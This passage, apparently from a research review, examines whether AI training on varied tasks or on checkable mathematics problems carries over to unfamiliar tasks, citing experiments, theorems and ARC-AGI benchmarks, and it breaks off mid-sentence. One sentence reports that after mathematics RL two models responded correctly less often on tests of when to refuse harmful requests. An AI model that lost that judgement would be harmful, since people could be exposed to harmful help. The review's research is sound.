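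*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on several overlapping families of tasks can handle any combination of them, even one far from anything in training, but nothing outside those combinations. Suppose house prices depend on size and age in some training towns, and on size and garden in others. The model could handle a town where size, age and garden all matter, but not one where the distance to a station matters. The south pole in the previous experiment is within this limit, because reversing the signs of a northern task gives a southern one. Goddard and colleagues cite another experiment in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

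Kwon and colleagues also found that overlapping families speed up training. Their model spends most of its training time learning what the tasks have in common, then quickly picks up the rest. Training on varied tasks may therefore help even when developers only care about those tasks.

Generalising to a new type of rule is harder than generalising to new coefficients in the same type of rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained transformers on linear rules and tested them on quadratic ones. The models did about as well as an ordinary linear model fitted to the examples in the prompt. Training on more linear tasks did not help.

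In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models apply a linear rule and then answer with an arbitrary symbol, which the prompt defined. Only the model trained on a wide range of symbols could use symbols it had not seen in training. But the wide range gave no advantage when the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one; training had varied the symbols but not the type of rule.

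Wang and colleagues found similar limits in Llama-3-8B, an open language model from 2024. The model had to sort words into ten groups by a random mathematical rule applied to its internal representation of each word. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they trained a much smaller model on this task, it learned to do it well. But the task is very strange and has no practical use, so the failure doesn't tell us much about useful tasks.

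### Broader text and held-out instructions

Language models offer evidence on a much larger scale, but with much less control. In 2018, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. In 2019, it trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages and tested it without fine-tuning, an approach called zero-shot testing. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, matching or beating three of four earlier systems trained on its more than 127,000 questions. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5.

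Amodei cites this change when he argues for broader training. But OpenAI also made the model more than ten times as large, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the wider range of text.

The model had also seen some translation during training. OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and some English pages quoted a French sentence and then translated it. Translation therefore made up a small part of the training loss, as do many other tasks that look new, because web pages contain questions with answers, articles with summaries and exercises with worked solutions. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide such text into tasks and measure their variety.

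In 2021, researchers began to hold out whole groups of tasks from training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on written instructions for some groups and tested it on the others. The model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 in zero-shot tests on 20 of 25 datasets, and adding more groups to training generally improved its scores on held-out groups. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, the same training made held-out scores worse. Sanh, Webson and colleagues ran a similar experiment that year with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

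These tests were harder than a random test set because the models had no instruction-tuning examples from the held-out groups. But each held-out task was a short question about ordinary text, and pre-training had probably included many like it. Instruction tuning could have succeeded largely by teaching the models to use what they already knew when given an instruction, which would be valuable but different from acquiring a new ability.

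### New levels and new games

Researchers who train agents in games can control the training tasks much better, because the agents usually start with no knowledge from text. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates each level. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. In some games, closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Since the new levels came from the same game, Procgen measured only train-to-test generalisation.

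DeepMind went further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with changing landscapes, objects, goals and other players. Its agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They then earned at least some reward on nearly all the games held out of training, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Each held-out game combined elements the agents already knew, such as walls to see past and objects to pick up. The result resembles that of Kwon and colleagues, in which a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a world with unfamiliar parts.

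### Adding environments for language-model agents

Recent work applies the same idea to language models that use software, search the web or play games. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments. Training an agent on a thousand different purchases on one website optimises its performance on that website. The objective doesn't include performance at another shop with different rules.

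*RLVE* (2025) has one of the better tests of this distinction. It trained four language models on collections of environments, each of which uses a program to generate and check problems, and varied the size of the collection. It then tested the models on 50 environments kept out of training. Every model did better on these when trained on a larger collection. Extra data can't explain the improvement, since even one environment can generate as many problems as needed. *RLVE* also cites earlier work on instruction tuning in which adding tasks helped more than adding examples of the same tasks. The held-out environments had the same general form as the training ones, though, since a program could generate and check their problems too.

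*Agent-World* (2026) tried the widest range, from no training environments up to 1,978. The average score on four tests of using software tools rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. About half of that gain came from one web-search test, where scores rose from 7% to 47%. Performance improved quickly up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. *Agent-World* attributes the early gains to better coverage of important patterns of interaction. This is reasonable, but the benchmark scores alone can't confirm it.

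In *EnvFactory* (2026), scores on a tool-use benchmark called BFCL also rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The last increase brought a smaller gain, but it added only 10 environments, while the previous one added 25. The experiment is too small to show where returns begin to diminish.

In *EnvScaler* (2026), fine-tuning on synthetic tool-use environments raised average scores by 11.6 points on one benchmark, 8.7 on another and 4.3 on a third. *EnvScaler* attributes the two larger gains to the fact that those benchmarks emphasise using several tools over many turns, which its training environments also require. If that is right, the gains were largest where the test most resembled training, as the coverage explanation would predict.

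*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports more distant transfer. Training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems in four environments improved mathematics scores more than training on 25,000 real contest problems. In one environment, the model had to work out a program from examples of its behaviour, and in another it had to predict a program's output. But the comparison changed the source of the problems as well as the number of environments, so either might explain the result.

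### One hundred games

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested in *GlyphBench* whether training on many games helps with ordinary reasoning problems. Their collection contains more than 360 games and similar tasks, drawn as grids of text symbols so that a language model can read them. They used RL to train one 4-billion-parameter model on 100 of these tasks. On new instances of the same tasks, the model's average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

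They then gave the model 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises, and compared it with copies trained on mathematics or programming.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| 100 games | 63.48% |

The advantage of games over mathematics was 1.19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.02. It is probably real on this benchmark, but small compared with the 6.25 points that mathematics training gained over the original model. The comparison also favours games, because a game can generate endless new instances, whereas the other two models had only 100 fixed problems each. Reasoning Gym also includes games and grid puzzles, which resemble the training games more than they resemble a typical mathematics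 problem.

The game-trained model did lead on algebra, which is harder to explain by resemblance to the games. Results on competition mathematics and software repairs were inconclusive. The main experiment always used 100 games, so it can't show how much the variety mattered. Ten games with the same total amount of play might have produced the same score.

### Training a model to adapt

Developers can also change what the loss rewards, and train a model to learn from its own failures or from reference material. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did this with a method called LaMer, a form of meta-learning. Ordinary RL treats each attempt at a task separately. LaMer lets the model try the same task up to three times. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The reward for the first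 attempt also includes part of what the model earns later:

$$G_0 = g_0 + 0.6\,g_1 + 0.36\,g_2$$

where $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the rewards from the three attempts. A first attempt that fails but uncovers useful information can therefore earn credit. The loss now directly rewards adapting to a task within the prompt, although still only on the training tasks.

Jiang and colleagues used a text-based simulation called ALFWorld to train a model on four kinds of household chore: moving an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it and heating it. They then tested the model on two kinds they had held out.

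| Held-out chore | Prompting only | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Find two objects and put them somewhere | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

The gains of about 23 and 14 points over ordinary RL are large, and both methods used the same number of attempts in training. But cooling an object is very similar to heating one, and moving two objects is mostly moving one object twice. In Minesweeper, LaMer did worse than the best ordinary method on the first attempt (44.1% against 52.0%) but much better within three attempts (74.4% against 55.1%), so the model had become better at using its failed attempts. Since the number of training tasks stayed the same, LaMer is evidence that a better training method helps, but it isn't evidence that more varied tasks do.

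In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate using dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, grammar book passages supplied in each prompt. Training covered four varieties of Romansh and seven other languages with few speakers. The reward was chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how many short strings of letters it shares with the correct one.

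The test used five unrelated languages, including Kalamang, Wolof and Guarani. One 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.27 after RL, up from 0.18 before training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the same model to reproduce the correct translations, lowered its average to 0.09, although it scored higher than RL on the Romansh varieties used in training (0.60 against 0.52). Without the notes in the prompt, the RL-trained model averaged 0.12 on the five languages, about the same as the original model. RL had therefore made it better at using the notes but had not taught it the languages.

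The model relied on some notes much more than others. For translation from English to Kalamang, Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested further models, each with one kind of note missing. The score was 0.35 with all the notes, 0.33 without the grammar passages, 0.27 without the translated sentences and 0.26 without the dictionary. Looking up words and imitating examples seem to explain most of the success. These skills should be useful for many other languages, so this is a better example of reach than the household chores. But the test kept the same task and the same layout of notes, and the languages were new only to the RL stage. Pre-training may well have included some Wolof or Guarani from the web.

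### How to tell reach from coverage

Most of the gains from adding environments could come from coverage, because a larger collection is more likely to include something close to each test. The test environments also usually share their tools, format or scoring method with the training environments. In the regression experiments, models did generalise beyond what training covered, but only to new values or combinations of things that already varied in training. The evidence supports training on a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't yet show that enough variety of any kind will prepare a model for tasks unlike any it was trained on.

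Test performance would level off under either explanation as developers add environments, so a plateau alone does not distinguish them. Gains from coverage end once every test task closely resembles a training task, and a model that has already learned a general method has little left to gain from more environments.

The more informative experiment would keep the closest training task fixed while adding others. Researchers could start with ten training environments and a distantly related test environment, then train new models on 100 and 1,000 environments, rejecting any addition closer to the test than the nearest of the original ten. All the models would get the same total amount of training. The test score should stay roughly flat if variety helps only through coverage, but keep rising if variety produces more general methods.

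Repeating this with tasks that differ more and more from the training tasks would show how far the benefit extends. The curve might rise for an unfamiliar shopping website, rise slowly for a new kind of office software and stay flat for managing a project over several months. *EnvScaler* has already grouped training environments by their similarity to a benchmark, so the first of these tests would be practical now. However, surface similarity could be misleading, because two environments that look different may require the same trick.

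Researchers could avoid relying on surface similarity by training a separate specialist copy of the model on each environment and finding which specialist does best on each held-out one. A model trained on all the environments would have to beat that best specialist, which would play the same role as task averaging in the regression experiments. If the model's lead grew with the number of environments, it would be doing more than reusing its most relevant training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues have already trained 25 single-game models alongside their model for 100 games, so a small version of this comparison is feasible. The held-out tasks should include newly invented games, whose rules and solutions can't be in the model's pre-training text.

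## Does reinforcement learning on checkable problems carry over to other tasks?

RL on mathematics or code alone covers a far narrower range of tasks than RL on a large collection of games and environments, but it still changes how a language model does other tasks, such as answering science questions, making plans or following instructions. The score on each of these tasks can rise (a gain), stay about the same or fall (forgetting). One training run often produces all three results, so an average over many tasks can hide both gains and forgetting.

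### How the training works

Training starts from a model that has already been through pre-training, usually called the base model. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, perhaps 16. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

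$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

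Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model, can teach a model steps it would never have written itself. But RL on checkable problems needs the model to succeed at least occasionally. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will get at least one right answer in about 81% of groups of 16 attempts, while a model that succeeds on 0.1% will get one in only 1.6% of groups.

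*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's initial success rate matters by rewarding models for producing one exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, produced the line about 3.5% of the time before this training. It made no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce the line reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Models also failed to learn the line if the researchers had first trained them to avoid it.

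These failures occurred with an all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues report that if the reward gives accurate partial credit, such as a higher score for text closer to the target, RL can teach a behaviour the base model almost never produces. But designing such a reward requires knowing what counts as progress, which is easy for a film quotation and much harder for an open research problem.

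### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared how many problems models could solve before and after RL when given different numbers of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems with a large number. They concluded that RL made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, without giving them new abilities.

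The measure they used, Pass@N, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If $R(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$ on one attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}N = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \Big[1 - \big(1 - R(x)\big)^N\Big]$$

Before RL, a model might solve one of a test's two problems on 40% of attempts and the other on 1%. After RL, it might solve the first on 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 20.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

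Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern on several tests but not all. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score with one attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its score with 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The BoxNet result agrees with the main reply to Yue and colleagues, ProRL (2025), which reported that longer RL training let models solve problems their base models could not.

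We shouldn't put much weight on small differences at 1,024 attempts. The AIME test has 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% is from 27 problems to 25. On the 2025 AIME, the same model rose from 23 to 25. A model can also reach a right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a wrong argument can still end in the right number. Cheng and colleagues cite a second reply to Yue and colleagues, in which Wen and colleagues found that the comparison can change when only answers with correct reasoning count.

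Cheng and colleagues also looked at how the models solved problems. They took 240 questions, collected 16 answers to each from the model before RL and 16 after, and used another language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of these, a binary search, in all 16 answers.

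About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacked a method, so this result does not establish that training produced new abilities. A method that the base model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, at least in training runs of this size. But the distinction between improving an ability and adding a new one is partly a matter of degree. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and nobody can tell which attempt was right, the ability is of little use until RL raises the success rate. The distinction matters for Ngo's problem because, if RL mainly selects among abilities the model already has, pre-training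 must supply whatever the model needs for an unfamiliar task.

### A limit set by the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turned the dependence on the base model into a theorem. They consider a simplified language model that writes a response of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and assume that every prompt has exactly one correct response. A reward query is one check of whether a response is correct. If the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$, RL can bring the error on such prompts down to $\varepsilon$ with roughly

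$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithms. The number $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features of the model separate the correct next token from the others.

This is manageable when $\alpha$ is 1%, because $1/\alpha$ is 100. But if the base model does no better on some prompts than picking each of $N$ tokens at random from $k$ options, $\alpha$ is $1/k^N$. With 10 options and 20 tokens, $1/\alpha$ is $10^{20}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to reduce the average error much below the base model's grows exponentially with $N$. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the base model and checks of complete responses.

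A combination lock shows why. A lock with 20 dials of 10 digits each has $10^{20}$ combinations, and if the only feedback is whether it opens, there may be no better method than trying them one by one. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 tries are enough. Similarly, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that rewarding each correct step reduces $k^N$ to about $Nk$. Developers can therefore avoid the limit if they can check the steps. Clay and colleagues saw the same benefit from partial credit.

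Real training may be far from this worst case. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable written solutions, and practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how many useful tasks are beyond a given base model. However, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report a sign of the limit in practice. On a set of mathematics problems, the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B generally gave correct answers a higher probability than its base model did, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability was zero for both.

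### What happens outside mathematics

The theorem concerns new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) also changed the rules of two tasks after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter model that can read text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model navigated a city using compass directions in training but "left" and "right" in the test.

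With text inputs, RL raised accuracy under the new navigation rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Under the new card-game rules, RL raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. But the new rules left most of each task unchanged, so adapting to them is much easier than going from card games to, say, medical questions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematical reasoning carry over to other tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models that had extra training in reasoning, then trained Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems with either RL or SFT. Gains from RL transferred to more kinds of task, and RL preserved general abilities better than SFT, which often caused forgetting.

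Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison with the same problems and two smaller models. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL raised the score on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 86.9% to 90.7%. The score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed little, from 77.6% to 76.1%. SFT lowered both scores, to 79.4% on SciQ and 30.1% on CommonsenseQA.

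The largest gain from RL, Qwen3-4B-Base's rise from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, needs more cautious interpretation. Each question has five possible answers, so the model started at the level of random guessing, even though the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without any extra training. Qwen3-4B-Base probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but did not use it under the test's scoring method. Learning to use that knowledge is a useful form of transfer, but practice at mathematics is very unlikely to have taught the model everyday facts.

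Cheng and colleagues give the clearest evidence that RL's effects vary between models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same mathematics problems with the same RL method. Both improved at mathematics overall. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell, although a few of these changes were tiny. The table shows some of the scores before and after RL.

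| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Science knowledge | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Health questions (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
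| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Testing only mathematics would have missed several changes. Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Neither showed a clear change on health questions. Both models also responded correctly less often on two tests of when to refuse harmful requests, with Qwen falling from 74.0% to 66.3% on one of them.

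The difference between the models may be due to their earlier training rather than their families. Gemma-3-12B-IT, unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, had already been trained to follow instructions, which could help explain why Qwen had more to gain on some tests. The large CoQA gain is also suspicious because GPT-2 scored 55 on this test. A score of 11.8 for a much larger and newer model probably reflects the form of its answers more than its ability to understand a passage.

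Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its planning score further, from 66.1% to 72.1%, and even its 2024 AIME score, from 33.1% to 46.2%. But the wider mixture did not prevent forgetting, as the tool-use score fell slightly further, from 22.7% to 20.6%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics improved their model's score on generated puzzles, but that test alone could not show what the model had forgotten.

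SFT usually did worse than RL outside mathematics in this experiment, but not always. It raised Qwen's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.4% to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% for RL. In mathematics, it scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 33.1% for RL. On other tests its scores often fell sharply, for example from 66.2% to 22.0% on following instructions. Both models scored exactly zero on two tests after SFT. One of these tests asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would get about half right. The models had probably stopped answering in the required form. That is a failure for users, but it doesn't mean the models had lost the knowledge.

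### Why one training run can have opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Let $\pi_0$ give the probability that the base model chooses each strategy on a new problem. Let $M$ be the set of strategies that work on this problem, and $S$ the set that training supports most strongly, judging by the training problems that resemble it. After long training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

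$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

The model drops every strategy outside $S$ and keeps the others in their original proportions. Suppose the base model calculates on 30% of attempts, uses trial and error on 20% and recalls a fact on 50%. If the training problems favour calculation and trial and error equally, these rise to 60% and 40%, and recall falls to zero. The model then does better on new problems that need calculation, because it chooses the right strategy twice as often. It can no longer solve problems that need recall, because it never tries that strategy. If the training problems have nothing in common with the new one, training favours no strategy over another, and performance on the new problem does not change.

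The theory also suggests that SFT forgets more because it keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, while RL preserves every strategy that works on the training problems. In the experiment, the demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why SFT harmed Gemma on more tests than it harmed Qwen. Cheng and colleagues also cite evidence that RL forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers.

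This account fits the results but would be hard to use for prediction. Developers would need to know which training problems the model treats as similar to a new task, and which strategies both require. The formula also assumes that the strategies exist before RL begins, so it can't be used to determine whether real training creates new ones.

### Can a model combine the skills it practised?

An unfamiliar task often requires familiar skills in a new combination. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested how well models do this on four sets of language tasks. In one of them, SCAN, the model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a list of actions. In the hardest version, the test commands require longer lists than any in training. Fu and Liu trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with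 supervised fine-tuning, then trained a copy of each further with reinforcement learning.

RL did better than SFT on every test, but usually by only a few percentage points. On the long SCAN commands, Llama-3.1-8B got 11.9% right after SFT and 18.5% after RL with an all-or-nothing reward. Giving partial credit for the right actions and structure raised the RL score to 23.4%.

Fu and Liu also counted how often at least one of ten attempts was right. On the long SCAN commands, this was 23.8% for the SFT model and 24.4% for the RL model with partial credit, which got 23.9% right on its first attempt. RL made the model choose the right combination much more consistently, but hardly increased the number of commands it could translate within ten attempts. This is what Yue and colleagues would expect, even though the new combinations never appeared in training. The model was also trained on the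 same kind of command it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that practice at mathematics helps models combine skills elsewhere.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can combine skills it was trained on separately. The tasks come from computer science and require the model to update a list or other data structure. A single-skill task might be to insert one number into a list, while a combined task is to work out the final list after a series of insertions and deletions.

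Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps made it better at those steps but often made little or no difference on combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved both. The difference was greatest when the model had to work on several branches and merge the results. All the models could do the separate steps almost perfectly, but after single-step training, accuracy on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as the inputs got longer. Similarly, in a small test with software tools, training on one function call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, whereas training on several calls helped with both.

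One reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time. He and colleagues prove a more general version of this and add that a long task can lead to situations that single-step training rarely includes. Conversely, a model that completes long tasks must at least get their first steps right, so good performance on whole tasks limits how often the model can fail at individual steps.

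Transfer was also weak when the harder task needed a skill that RL had not covered. Training on trees that sort single numbers only slightly improved performance on trees that sort points in two dimensions, which also require splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on the harder task helped much more. Models also improved only modestly when the familiar problem was presented as a story about clinic appointments.

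This supports the argument for coverage, because developers seem to need tasks that include both the skills and their combinations. However, the RL runs in the main experiments lasted only 30 training steps, and He and colleagues used models without heavy training in reasoning. A much longer run might teach more general methods for handling problems with many steps. The experiment shows that practising the parts doesn't automatically teach a model these methods.

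### Looking for the source of transfer inside the model

We can't tell from scores alone whether RL strengthens one general mechanism or makes many separate changes. Shi and colleagues looked for a general mechanism by comparing the internal activity of their models before and after mathematics RL. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that breaks the activity of two or more models into a shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time. Because the list is shared, they could check how strongly each feature was active in each model.

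Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were nearly unique to the trained model, most of them early in training. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes and kept most of the base model's features. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts what the base model already has.

To find features behind transfer, Shi and colleagues took five tests outside mathematics and selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions and kept only those found in all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

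They then set the features to zero in the RL models and to a high value in the base models. They also did this on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. They had not used either test to find the features.

| Change to the features | Model | LogiQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off after RL | Qwen3-4B | −24.5 | −17.6 |
| Switched off after RL | Qwen2.5-7B | −24.0 | −11.8 |
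| Turned up in the base model | Qwen3-4B | +23.3 | +28.2 |
| Turned up in the base model | Qwen2.5-7B | +24.0 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control a general mechanism and that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. The results suggest that the same features affect several kinds of question. But the table includes only questions that the base model failed and the RL model solved, so the base model started at 0% and could only improve, while the RL model started at 100% and could only get worse.

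Random guessing could account for the gains on PIQA and LogiQA from turning the features up. A model that guessed would get about half of these PIQA questions right, because each has two possible answers, and about a quarter of the LogiQA questions, which have four. The gains in the table are no larger than that. SciQ also has four options, but its gains of 38.0 and 55.6 points are well above the level of guessing, so randomness can't explain everything. Researchers could find out how much it explains by making equally large changes to randomly chosen features and by scoring the models on all the questions. Until then, the experiment is suggestive evidence for a shared mechanism, and much weaker evidence that turning up that mechanism makes a model better overall.

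### Would much larger training runs change the results?

Leading laboratories train far larger models with far more RL than these open studies. Cheng and colleagues' models had 12 to 14 billion parameters and wrote about 1.6 million answers during the main runs. In He and colleagues' main experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 19,000 answers in each run. Larger models might have more abilities for RL to strengthen. Longer training might develop abilities that are barely detectable at first, but it might also cause more forgetting.

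Researchers can't reliably predict transfer by extending the curves from small runs. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to predict the next 150. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning, the tasks that would show transfer.

The most useful evidence a laboratory could provide would come from a set of models with the same pre-training. One would get no RL, one would get RL only on mathematics and code, and one would get RL on the usual broad mixture of tasks. A fourth would be trained only to answer in the required form, so that researchers could separate better reasoning from better presentation. The laboratory would save copies of each model throughout training and disclose which tasks it used, so that outside researchers could choose tests unlike the training tasks.

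Some of these tests should have no automatic check, since Amodei claims that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on uncheckable ones. Experts could judge research plans or legal advice without knowing which model wrote them. For each test, the laboratory would need to report whether each model improved, stayed the same or lost ability, along with results from many attempts and checks of the reasoning. It would be strong evidence for Amodei's claim if the model trained only on mathematics and code kept improving at expert-judged work with more training, and the model trained only on the form of its answers did not. If the first model's gains stayed close to mathematics and code while the broadly trained model improved elsewhere, developers would have good reason to keep building training tasks for each new field.

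## How do current systems handle unfamiliar tasks and real work?

Most of the experiments described so far used small or medium-sized models. The strongest commercial systems have had far more training, and outsiders know little about what it contained, so they find it hard to tell which tasks are new to these systems. Researchers can get round this by inventing tests that nobody could have practised directly. The best known are the three versions of ARC-AGI (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Chollet created the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now builds the tests and publishes the scores.

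### Puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, not language or specialist knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires more steps of reasoning than ARC-AGI-1. In one type of puzzle, for example, the top of each grid might show a blue shape with one hole and a red shape with two, above grey shapes with various outlines. In the "after" grids, the grey shapes with one hole have turned blue and those with two have turned red. The solver has to realise that the top of the grid is a key and that only the number of holes matters, then apply this to a new grid whose key uses other colours. The foundation tested the puzzles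 on more than 400 untrained people. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a kind of maze, deal with guards, and then predict where moving patrols will be. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

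The foundation made 25 of the games public and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is an unusually precise test of whether a task is new, but it compares the games only with each other, so it can't show how close they are to a model's training data.

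Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. If a model completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$ actions, its score for the level is

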